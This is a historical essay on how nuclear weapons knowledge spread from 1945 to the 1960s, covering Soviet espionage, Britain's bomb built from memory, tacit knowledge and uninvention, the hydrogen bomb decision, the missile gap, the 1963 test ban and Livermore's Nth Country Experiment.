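In 1945 American forecasts of the time the Soviet Union would need to build its first bomb ranged from three years to Groves's 20. Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected it to take three or four years, and Franck's committee in Chicago made a similar estimate. These scientists were thinking mainly of the physics, which their Soviet colleagues understood as well as they did. Groves knew how hard it had been to build the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, even in the world's richest industrial country, and he doubted that Soviet industry could do the same. He also knew about the secret effort to buy up uranium ore.

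After the war, intelligence analysts took over the question of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, with very little evidence from inside the country. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that a Soviet bomb was possible by the middle of 1950 and most likely by the middle of 1953. It was still giving those dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test. An American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the explosion, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

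The scientists came closest to predicting how long the American monopoly would last, partly because espionage helped the Soviet Union end it sooner. Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without that help. If he is right, the scientists' prediction would have been slightly too pessimistic without the spying and the CIA's too optimistic by only a year or two, while Groves would still have been badly wrong.

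### The attempt to corner uranium

Groves had some reason to count on the ore shortage. In 1944 the United States and Britain created a joint trust to buy uranium, especially from the Belgian Congo, which had the richest known deposit. By the end of the war the two governments held most of the world's high-grade ore, and the shortage hampered the Soviet project.

Captured German stocks eased the Soviet uranium shortage. American and Soviet teams raced to find uranium as Germany collapsed, and although the Americans removed most of it, Soviet physicists found about 100 tonnes they had left. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, said that German uranium allowed his first reactor to start about a year earlier. Lower estimates of the time saved by all the spies together are also about a year, but starting an experimental reactor a year earlier did not necessarily bring the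 bomb forward by as much. The Soviet government then opened mines in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and its zone of Germany, and put very large numbers of people to work mining low-grade ore.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the spies undermined the policy of denying uranium to the Soviet Union. It draws on the historian Michael Gordin, who explains that the country's low-grade ore was good enough for making plutonium, but that enriching enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. The stolen design gave Soviet leaders a way to use plutonium. Their enrichment plant ran into serious trouble and produced no weapons-grade uranium until after the 1949 test.

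Even without espionage, Soviet physicists could have read about the plutonium route in the Smyth Report in August 1945. But the report left out implosion, which a plutonium bomb needs. Espionage therefore weakened the ore policy mainly through what Fuchs and Hall revealed about the bomb's design.

### How much time the spies saved

Ord gives one to two years as the usual estimate of the time that spying saved the Soviet programme. He takes the upper figure from Richard Rhodes, a historian of the bomb, who bases it mainly on when Soviet physicists learned about plutonium. Spies told them in March 1943, 29 months before the Smyth Report appeared. But the Soviet programme was then still tiny and short of uranium. In 1943 and 1944 it could plan to use plutonium but could not make any, so the early news probably saved much less than 29 months.

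The later information saved effort mainly by removing choices. Soviet leaders knew that a plutonium bomb had worked, so they could give it priority instead of pursuing every route at once as the Americans had. They also had the American design. Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb's designers, already had a team working on a Soviet design when he received Fuchs's documents in the second half of 1945, but he and his colleagues decided that copying the American one would be safer.

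Whatever documents it obtained, the Soviet Union still had to mine the ore, purify graphite, build reactors and a chemical plant, and train people to run them, in a country that the war had devastated. The first reactor for producing plutonium in quantity started up only in June 1948, and it took about another year to yield enough for a bomb. The design was ready by then. Fuchs could therefore have brought the test forward only by the extra time, after the plutonium was ready, that the Soviet Union would have needed to finish a design without him.

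Designing the copy was hard work. When Khariton asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. His scientists knew little about production, and in 1948 the government brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as his deputy. The explosives and the electrical system for detonating them were especially difficult. Khariton wrote in the 1990s that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". He had a reason to play down the spies' contribution, because Soviet scientists and retired intelligence officers were then arguing over who deserved the credit, but MacKenzie's account of the practical difficulties supports him.

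Gordin goes further and doubts that the Soviet Union saved any time. Stalin had ordered his scientists to follow the American path because he thought it the fastest and most reliable. But Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, trusted neither the scientists nor the spies, and he feared that the stolen papers might be American disinformation. Only Kurchatov, Khariton and a few others saw them, so many of the scientists worked out results that their superiors already had from the spies. If a result agreed with the stolen figure, Beria had some assurance that the scientist was competent and the document genuine. The design had come from both Fuchs and Hall, which further reassured men who expected to be shot if the bomb failed.

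A more trusting government would have saved the time spent on all this checking. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues, however, that checking a design is normally easier than finding one, and Gordin himself accepts that the documents removed a great deal of uncertainty. The next Soviet plutonium bomb, tested in September 1951, was lighter, more powerful and of Soviet design. The designers had given the copy priority, so without it they might have finished their own bomb somewhat earlier. This evidence fits a saving of one to two years better than no saving or three years, but the estimate is still a judgement about how the Soviet programme would have gone without the documents.

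Even a small saving of time may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean attack on the South until 1950. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes his change of mind partly to his belief that a Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening, and suggests that without espionage the Korean War might have come later or not at all. That is possible, but by 1950 the communists had also won the civil war in China and American combat troops had left South Korea, so nobody can say how much the bomb contributed to his decision.

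### Britain builds from memory

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. The Atomic Energy Act had cut it off from American information the previous summer, and it could no longer count on American protection. Several of its scientists had played central roles at Los Alamos, among them Rudolf Peierls, Fuchs and Geoffrey Taylor, an expert on fluid flow who had helped the Americans understand implosion.

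The Los Alamos veterans wrote from memory what they called a working manual, hoping it would let Britain duplicate the American bomb without repeating the laborious work behind it. Fuchs was especially useful because he remembered Los Alamos outstandingly well, having spied there, and unlike his colleagues he had taken papers away with him. For nearly three years he helped the British reproduce a design he had already given to the Soviet Union.

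The British veterans of Los Alamos could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked. They were much less sure how to make the parts, because they had not been involved in every aspect of the laboratory's work. Their knowledge of how to work plutonium metal was sketchy, and nobody knew how to make containers that molten plutonium would not attack. They also had to repeat experiments whose numerical results were still in New Mexico. Even where they felt confident, as with the explosives, the manufacturing went wrong in ways nobody had predicted.

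In November 1944, planners expected a post-war atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people, including those who developed reactors. By the start of 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

The British design also began to differ from the American one. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground. The British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete bomb and wanted the crew to finish the assembly in the air. Worry about an accident during that step led William Penney, the head of the project, to change the central part of the design in September 1950, and the team changed it again in 1951. They made these changes reluctantly, because they had wanted the security of a design that had already worked. Serious problems remained until the last months before the test.

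Britain took five years and nine months from the decision to the explosion, about a year and a half longer than the Soviet Union had taken from receiving Fuchs's description. This difference is a poor test of whether papers are a better guide than people, because the two projects had different resources. Stalin gave his project everything its leaders asked for, while other British departments were slow to release skilled staff to Penney's project, and Britain spent less on producing fissile material. Britain's plutonium became available only in 1952, so it could not have tested a bomb much earlier even if its scientists had remembered Los Alamos perfectly. The growth of the staff and the changes to the design are clearer evidence of the shortage of practical knowledge than the date of the test.

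### The argument for uninvention

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh use the Soviet and British copies to argue that, contrary to common belief, the bomb could be uninvented. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they grant that nuclear physics will stay in the textbooks. But they maintain that designing and making a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which is lost when the people who have it die without training successors. If all countries stopped designing and producing nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, the skill might disappear. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying surviving documents.

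Their first evidence comes from Los Alamos. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber could already explain the essential idea of the bomb to new recruits in five lectures. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner advised him not to join the laboratory, because a bomb would be easy to make once the plutonium was available. The original plan called for about 40 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, most of whom were working on practical problems that the physicists had overlooked or underestimated.

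MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said these did not contain everything they knew. One said that the programs accounted for 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half. The designers corrected the programs against explosive tests, and counted a prediction as pretty good if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it.

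For the rest, the designers relied on judgement, which they learned by working beside experienced colleagues. A newcomer with a suitable scientific background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put it all into a classified textbook but gave up. Another said the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s.

Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and they had a reason to stress judgement because the more their work depended on it, the stronger their case for continued tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but report that the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge important, as did the computing specialists. A greater weakness of the evidence is that most of the interviewees had worked on compact, advanced weapons with narrow margins for error. Simpler bombs tolerate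 more error, and a country building its first would probably choose a simple one.

The record of countries that built a bomb without an experienced team is therefore better evidence about proliferation than the interviews about judgement. France did so by 1960 and China by 1964, and both spent years on practical engineering. As far as anyone can tell from the published record, every later programme took longer than the Manhattan Project, including those with a design to copy. That is what one would expect if newcomers had to redevelop the skills themselves.

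### Skills lost and rebuilt

The same record is also the best evidence against uninvention. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each lacked some or all of the Americans' practical skill, but each acquired it within about a decade, and their first tests all worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that these successes count against any strong version of their view, since people who lacked an essential skill should have failed more often.

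The clearest early failures happened in the United States. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, and gave its staff access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Livermore's first two bombs fizzled in 1953, one so feebly that it left its test tower standing. The designers had deliberately avoided the Los Alamos designs and tried an unusual material, so the failures are weak evidence about how they would have managed with a copy. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, nevertheless treats them as proof that building a bomb is hard even for capable people with all the documents.

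The length of the national programmes is also ambiguous, because every country had to produce its fissile material as well as design a bomb, and production took much of the time. Livermore could draw on existing American stocks, unlike the foreign programmes in the comparison. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long design alone takes. Without that estimate, nobody can say how long the loss of tacit knowledge would delay a country that already had the material.

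Mackenzie and Spinardi make several other concessions. Governments will not forget that atomic bombs work, and this knowledge will encourage them to persist through early failures. Some of the skill would survive even if every weapons laboratory closed, because engineers in the civilian nuclear industry learn to handle fissile material, and armies and mining companies employ people who understand precisely shaped explosions. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

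The skills bomb-makers need also change over time, because manufacturers build some of them into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted one generally had to hire somebody who had worked with its inventor at Berkeley, despite the published papers. Today a laboratory can buy an accelerator. A future bomb programme could likewise buy computers and machine tools that Khariton and Penney had to do without. It would still need people who could use them, and MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that before 1991 Iraq bought a great deal of advanced equipment without building a bomb.

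Dennis concludes more modestly that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but makes early failures more likely, raises the cost and delays the result. This fits the cases better than uninvention does. Other governments can use the delay to notice the programme and respond.

That delay could still be valuable after disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a nuclear weapons complex, along with the loss of materials and institutions and a change in what people think the weapons are for. On this view, rebuilding only has to take long enough for inspectors to detect it.

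American weapons-makers have since suffered a small loss of this kind. In the 2000s they found they could no longer make Fogbank, a classified material in some of their warheads, because they had kept few records of the process and most of the people who knew it had retired. They recovered it after several years of trial and error. They had existing warheads to examine and a large, well-funded weapons industry to help, advantages that a country starting again after two generations of disarmament would lack.

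## The hydrogen bomb and the missile gap, 1949–1963

After the Soviet test of August 1949, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to guess what the other would build next, because both hid their programmes. Both tended to assume the worst. The first guess concerned the hydrogen bomb, which takes much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Edward Teller and other American physicists had been thinking about one since 1942 and called it the "Super". They hoped to use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. If the deuterium ignited, adding more of it would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted. In 1949 nobody in either country knew how to make such a bomb work.

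### The advisers' case against the Super

In October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, on the scale of the wartime project if necessary. Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, also campaigned for it. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer.

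The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present supported an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But they warned that theory could not settle whether a design would work and that only building and exploding one would.

Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to make the Super. It would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, could not be aimed only at military targets, and "might become a weapon of genocide". They also thought the country could manage without it, because if the Soviet Union used a Super, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. Finally, they did not want anyone to show that such a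 weapon could work, because they thought mankind would be better off without that knowledge.

The six also hoped that American restraint would set an example. Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, could not see why Stalin would follow it, and neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave him a good reason. But the six's argument about retaliation did not depend on Soviet restraint, and their opponents could not easily rebut it.

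### Truman decides in private

The commissioners split three to two in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the memorandum they sent to Truman in November. David Lilienthal, Henry Smyth and Sumner Pike advised against going ahead. Smyth argued that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to proceed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about international control, and to build the bomb if that failed. Dean feared that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a monopoly.

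All five accepted that Soviet scientists knew the basic ideas and could probably develop the weapon about as fast as the Americans. They expected programmes in both countries to intensify the arms race "in a new way". They also told Truman that the general principles were so well known that public discussion would reveal no secrets.

Truman nevertheless kept the question secret. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, described the consequences in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. A senator mentioned the Super on television on 1 November, but the first newspaper story appeared almost three weeks later. George Kennan, who was advising Acheson on the policy, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had or how powerful they were. The scientists who opposed the Super respected the secrecy rules and did not lobby, while its supporters pressed their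 case in the Pentagon and Congress. When the press began to cover the subject in January, Truman hurried to decide before a public debate could start.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb argued mainly from what the Soviet Union might do. *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949) argued that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to refrain from building it on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. On 31 January 1950 Truman met for seven minutes with the three men he had asked for advice: Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when they all nodded, he said there was no choice.

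In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), Truman said only that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission "to continue its work" on atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Six weeks later, after Klaus Fuchs's confession had become public, he secretly ordered an all-out programme.

### The test ban that nobody proposed

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two advisers, had condemned the Super as strongly as their colleagues, but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop such weapons. The pledge would need no inspectors, because a country could not be sure it had the weapon until it tested one, and other countries would probably detect the test, as the Americans had just detected the Soviet one.

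Bundy argues that this was close to a proposal for a thermonuclear test ban, and that one more discussion might have turned it into one. It would not have required the Soviet government to admit foreigners, the obstacle that had blocked the Baruch Plan. Research on paper could have continued. But nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the idea, and no one presented it to Truman as an option.

The obvious risk was that the Soviet Union would prepare in secret, test first and gain a lead. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later compared the dates of the American and Soviet tests. He concluded that the United States could have done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up in time, protected meanwhile by its far larger stock of fission bombs. Bundy finds the technical argument convincing, but thinks no president could have survived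 the political damage of appearing to fall behind. His objection is stronger against unilateral restraint than against a ban, because under a ban the president could have pointed out that the Soviets had broken an agreement.

A ban could prevent the hydrogen bomb only if it came before the first successful test. Vannevar Bush saw this in 1952 and urged Acheson to postpone that autumn's test and seek an agreement first. By then the programme was succeeding, and officials were even less willing to wait. In a letter published by the U.S. State Department, William Foster, the acting defence secretary, wrote that it would be "disastrous" if the Russians developed a usable stock of such weapons first. The test went ahead on 1 November 1952, and the device exploded with the force of more than 10 million tons of TNT.

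Nobody knows whether Stalin would have agreed to a ban. He already had two teams working on hydrogen bombs, and Bundy does not claim that he would have accepted. But Truman would have lost little by proposing a ban, and a Soviet refusal would have strengthened his public case for the bomb.

### Who gave away the secret?

Hans Bethe said that the atomic bomb had rested on no real secret, but that with the hydrogen bomb, "this time we have a real secret to protect", as the Federation of American Scientists quotes him. In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, and his colleagues showed that the Super would need far more of a scarce ingredient than Teller had assumed, and that its fuel would probably stop burning even if it could be ignited. Early in 1951, a year after Truman's decision, Ulam and Teller found the idea Bethe meant, which was to use an ordinary atomic bomb to compress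 a separate charge of fusion fuel before it burned.

Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946. In a secret history written in May 1952, Bethe argued that Fuchs could only have misled the Soviet Union about the hydrogen bomb, because every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong. Bethe said the successful idea had come from "a series of accidents", and he thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if Soviet physicists had taken the same course. Teller replied that the new idea was a fairly slight change to what was known in 1946.

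This was also an argument about Oppenheimer. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) explain in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that if Teller was right, opponents of the Super might have thrown away an American lead over a rival that already had the essentials, but if Bethe was right, they had opposed a design that did not work.

Soviet documents released in the 1990s show that each was partly right. The historian Gennady Gorelik describes them in *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, published in Scientific American. Fuchs did hand over the central idea in a spring 1948 report to Soviet intelligence, which included an early scheme he had worked on for using an atomic bomb's radiation to compress fusion fuel. But Yakov Zeldovich, the physicist who studied the report, failed to see its importance. His team spent years on a Soviet version of the original Super and by January 1954 had reached a dead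 end, much as Bethe had predicted.

Bethe did not foresee that the report would also spur the Soviet programme. Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American programme, although the American work was then small, and set up a second team. It included Andrei Sakharov, who within months had invented a different design, the "Layer Cake". The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953, with about 20 times the force of the Nagasaki bomb. It was a usable weapon, unlike the American device of 1952, which weighed some 80 tons. American experts nonetheless often said that the Soviet bomb was not a true hydrogen bomb, because designers could not enlarge it indefinitely.

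Sakharov and Zeldovich reached the more powerful approach, which Sakharov called the "Third Idea", in the spring of 1954, and tested it in November 1955. There are several explanations of how they got there:

- German Goncharov, a veteran of Sakharov's group, believed that Fuchs's old report came back into use after a huge American test in March 1954 showed how much more was possible. Gorelik found no evidence that anyone in the Soviet project made that comparison at the time.
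- Thomas Reed, an American weapons designer, proposed a second spy. Historians called the case sketchy when he and a co-author published it, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).
- Gorelik thinks that Sakharov had the idea himself, and that Zeldovich then recognised what he had missed in 1948. Sakharov had no access to the report, so he would have thought that Zeldovich had reached the same point independently.
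- In *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990), an article written before the archives opened, the suspect is the American test of 1952, whose fallout could have shown that the fuel had been strongly compressed.

Fallout can reveal a lot about a weapon. Bethe and three colleagues used debris from the Layer Cake to estimate how much uranium the bomb contained and to work out that it was a different kind of weapon from the American one. Bethe also told Hirsch and Mathews that British scientists had admitted learning the secret from Soviet debris that the Americans had given them. But the Soviet dates fit the theory poorly, because the Soviet teams would hardly have spent another year on their old designs if the debris of November 1952 had revealed the answer. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague had tried to collect traces of the test from fresh snow, but that a chemist absent-mindedly poured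 the sample down the drain.

Yuli Khariton insisted that the Soviet hydrogen bomb, unlike the first Soviet atomic bomb, was not a copy. He and two other veterans answered the fallout theory in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996). Goncharov wrote in *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) that espionage had helped the early work but that many important ideas were Soviet.

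Bethe's "real secret" had lasted about three years. The best evidence that Soviet designers discovered it independently is Sakharov's earlier work. In January 1949 he suggested using an additional atomic bomb to compress the Layer Cake, but he did not know how to compress it evenly from all sides. The first sketch of the Third Idea shows a Layer Cake in a heavy box with an atomic bomb beside it. Wellerstein and Geist therefore suspect that the Layer Cake, supposedly a dead end, led Soviet designers to the answer. A hint from Zeldovich or a spy is still possible, but it is not needed to explain the discovery.

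### The missile gap

By the mid-1950s both countries could destroy a city with a single bomb, and the American government worried more about how the Soviet Union would deliver one. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States in about half an hour. In October a rocket of the same type launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Gaither committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned in November that by 1959 a surprise missile attack might destroy most American bombers on the ground.

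Daniel Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force, the following summer. He later recalled that secret estimates at the time predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. He and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect it. The estimates described what Soviet factories could produce if the government made a great effort. Analysts had little evidence of what the factories were producing, and it seemed safer to plan for the larger number.

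Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistaken belief in a missile gap by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. In fact his government had decided not to build many of the first type, which was enormous, slow to fuel and needed a conspicuous launch site. His bluff depended on preventing foreigners from travelling freely and counting the missiles. Secrecy also protected the few missiles he had, which stood in the open, where an enemy who knew their location could have destroyed them.

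American secrecy prolonged the error. U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no large missile force. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he was unwilling to reveal the flights to disprove it. The photographs covered only part of the country, so air force officers could argue that the missiles were somewhere else, as Groves had once argued about a German bomb. John Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

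In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, which ended the flights. In August a satellite from the secret American Corona series returned its first film to earth. That mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. As more film arrived, analysts ruled out more of the suspected sites, and in September 1961 they lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Ellsberg remembered that only four were actually found, all at Plesetsk in the north. The United States had about 40 ICBMs, so it was ahead on either figure.

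### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the measures one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The second state responds with measures of its own, and both can end up worse off even if neither wants a war. The problem is worse when each side hides its preparations, because neither can tell the other's defensive measures from preparations for an attack.

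Soviet leaders had reacted in this way to Fuchs's report in 1948, as had Truman to the Soviet test in 1949. During the missile gap, Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength partly to deter an American attack. American officials responded with more missiles, which left the Soviet Union with a real disadvantage to make up. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced publicly that the United States was well ahead. Nine days later the Soviet Union set off the largest explosion ever made, in a test it had already planned. The following year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Historians generally count offsetting American superiority and defending Cuba among his reasons.

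Both stockpiles grew throughout this period. The American figures in the table come from declassified government records, while the Soviet figures are later estimates by independent analysts.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | about 300 | about 5 |
| 1955 | about 2,400 | about 200 |
| 1960 | about 18,600 | about 1,600 |
| 1963 | about 28,000 | about 4,200 |

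The security dilemma only partly explains these numbers. The United States added about 16,000 weapons between 1955 and 1960, far more than it needed to match even exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength. It had built many new plants during the Korean War, and the army, navy and air force each wanted their own weapons. Secrecy inside the government also made the growth harder to limit. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, drew up its war plans with little outside review, so few civilians could judge whether it needed all the weapons it asked for.

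### Detection and the treaty of 1963

A government will accept a limit on its weapons only if it expects to discover cheating before the cheating becomes dangerous. In 1946, detecting cheating had seemed to require inspectors on Soviet soil. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, and Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. Satellites later gave the Americans much of the same information without his consent. The Americans could then count launchers and consider limiting them. In 1972 the two countries signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles, relying on satellites to check compliance.

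Seeing the other side's weapons was also dangerous, because the photographs that showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had also showed where they were. During the Berlin crisis, in September 1961, Carl Kaysen, a member of Kennedy's staff, sketched a plan for destroying Soviet long-range forces in a small surprise attack. Kennedy did not adopt it, but the possibility of such an attack shows why a weaker country might prefer to hide its weapons. Counting missiles became safer for both sides when the missiles were in hardened silos or submarines and could survive an attack.

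The first important limit was on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in 1958 and suspended testing until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The main difficulty was underground explosions, which could look like earthquakes on seismographs. The Americans wanted several inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would spy, offered only two or three.

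The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, avoided the dispute by allowing underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect violations from outside. Fermi and Rabi had relied on the same principle in 1949, but by 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and they kept improving them through underground tests. The treaty reduced fallout, so governments could learn less from analysing it. Teller, who had opposed the treaty, later regretted not telling the Senate that it would cut off a good source of information about Soviet weapons.

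### Would better information have stopped the race?

Bundy blamed secrecy for narrowing the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb, but he thought Cold War distrust mattered more. The Soviet Union had recently blockaded Berlin, communists had won in China, and Truman and Acheson had learned not to trust Stalin. They believed that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, and a spy in Sakharov's laboratory would have strengthened the case for an American one by reporting that Soviet work was already under way.

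The missile gap is a better candidate, since American fears were mistaken. But Kennedy continued the build-up after satellites had revealed the mistake, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Some of his advisers thought a few hundred would be enough. According to later accounts, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, replied that Congress would not accept a much smaller number. The mistaken estimate had helped create political pressure for more missiles, and that pressure remained after the estimate was corrected.

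The timing of the test ban also supports the political explanation. American aircraft could detect a Soviet explosion in the atmosphere in 1949, yet the two governments took another 14 years to ban such tests. Detection made it possible to rely on a ban without inspectors, but the leaders also had to want one. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to the ban after Stalin had died, fallout had alarmed the public, and the Cuban crisis had brought them close to nuclear war.

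## Weapon designs worked out from open sources, 1964–1979

By early 1964 four countries had tested atomic bombs and China was about to become the fifth. Analysts in Washington spoke of the "Nth country problem", with N standing for whichever country came next. Bomb designs were still secret under American law, but scientists had published a great deal about nuclear physics, reactors and explosives since the war. Nobody had checked whether a newcomer could design a bomb from this literature, so the Livermore weapons laboratory ran an experiment to find out. Fifteen years later a freelance journalist worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, and the government went to court to stop a magazine from printing his article.

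### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore wanted to know whether a few capable physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified information. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, edited the laboratory's account, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967). The bomb had to have a "militarily significant yield", which the laboratory defined only by saying that a small number of such bombs should significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations.

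David Dobson, from Berkeley, and David Pipkorn, from the University of Illinois, started work on the project half time in May 1964. Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined them full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for other work at the laboratory in 1966. All three had received their doctorates in 1964. Selden recalled that at his job interview he tried hard to show all the nuclear physics he knew, and found it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew. He didn't understand why until he heard about the experiment.

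The physicists could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory's staff to do calculations and experiments for them. They had to submit every request in writing, and a committee replied the same way. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The staff answered only what the physicists asked. Frank compared them to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

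The three also needed security clearances, because under the Atomic Energy Act any bomb they designed would be Restricted Data, whatever sources they used. Somebody remarked that the proper marking for their work was "Unclassified-Restricted Data".

Dobson and Selden kept a record of everything that might have given them a hint. Dobson noted that most of the remarks they recorded would have meant nothing from a stranger, and were informative only because the people making them knew about weapons. In the autumn of 1965, for example, a secretary hurried around the department collecting notices of a seminar, which had apparently gone out before anyone had declassified them. The two men concluded that the seminar's subject must be important to the laboratory.

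### The hypothetical test and the verdict

The physicists chose a plutonium implosion design. They could have finished a gun-type uranium design much sooner, but they thought implosion had more potential and was a more challenging and appealing problem. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, observed that this was a natural choice for a scientist, but a government might care more about quick results.

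They had a first complete design by December 1965. They did not submit it because they wanted to be sure the bomb would work and thought the remaining calculations would take a month or two. The calculations took most of another year, and they later wrote that they would have submitted a design at the earlier stage if they had known this. They finished a full report in December 1966, after about three man-years of work. The 1967 report puts the time spent writing it up at about half a man-year, while Dobson and colleagues later put the final report and other documentation at almost half of the total.

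In April 1967 the laboratory's staff carried out a hypothetical test by working out what the bomb would have done. On 10 April the committee gave the physicists a party with a small cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". Dobson and Selden then spent more than a year giving briefings in the style of a television news programme to officials at the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department, Los Alamos and elsewhere.

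In January 2025 the National Security Archive (2025), a private group in Washington that obtains and publishes government documents, released new papers on the experiment. In one, a State Department official invites colleagues to a briefing and tells them that the three had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". In another, Frank introduces the briefing by explaining that the public could know that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded, but that almost any further detail was secret.

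Many years later, Dobson recalled that after the last briefing at Livermore, Frank had told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The National Security Archive writes that they had not known until then whether the design could work. But the laboratory's reports show that it gave them the test results in April 1967, so Frank was probably restating plainly what they had already heard.

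### Why three beginners got so far

Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden compared themselves with the wartime team at Los Alamos, which had more people, more experience and some of the world's best physicists. They thought their own advantages were "knowing that a bomb could be built" and the large scientific literature published since 1945. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) quotes an interview in which Dobson called the first of these the big advantage they had over Fermi and Teller. General Groves had made the same point to Congress in 1945. Burr's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003) reports his testimony that the big secret was that "the thing went off", and that the world's scientists had learned more from this than they could have from anything else. The experiment cannot show how much each advantage helped, since the physicists had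 both from the start.

What they learned also helped them judge other countries' progress. They wrote in their December 1966 report that China might test a hydrogen bomb within about a year, and China did so the following June.

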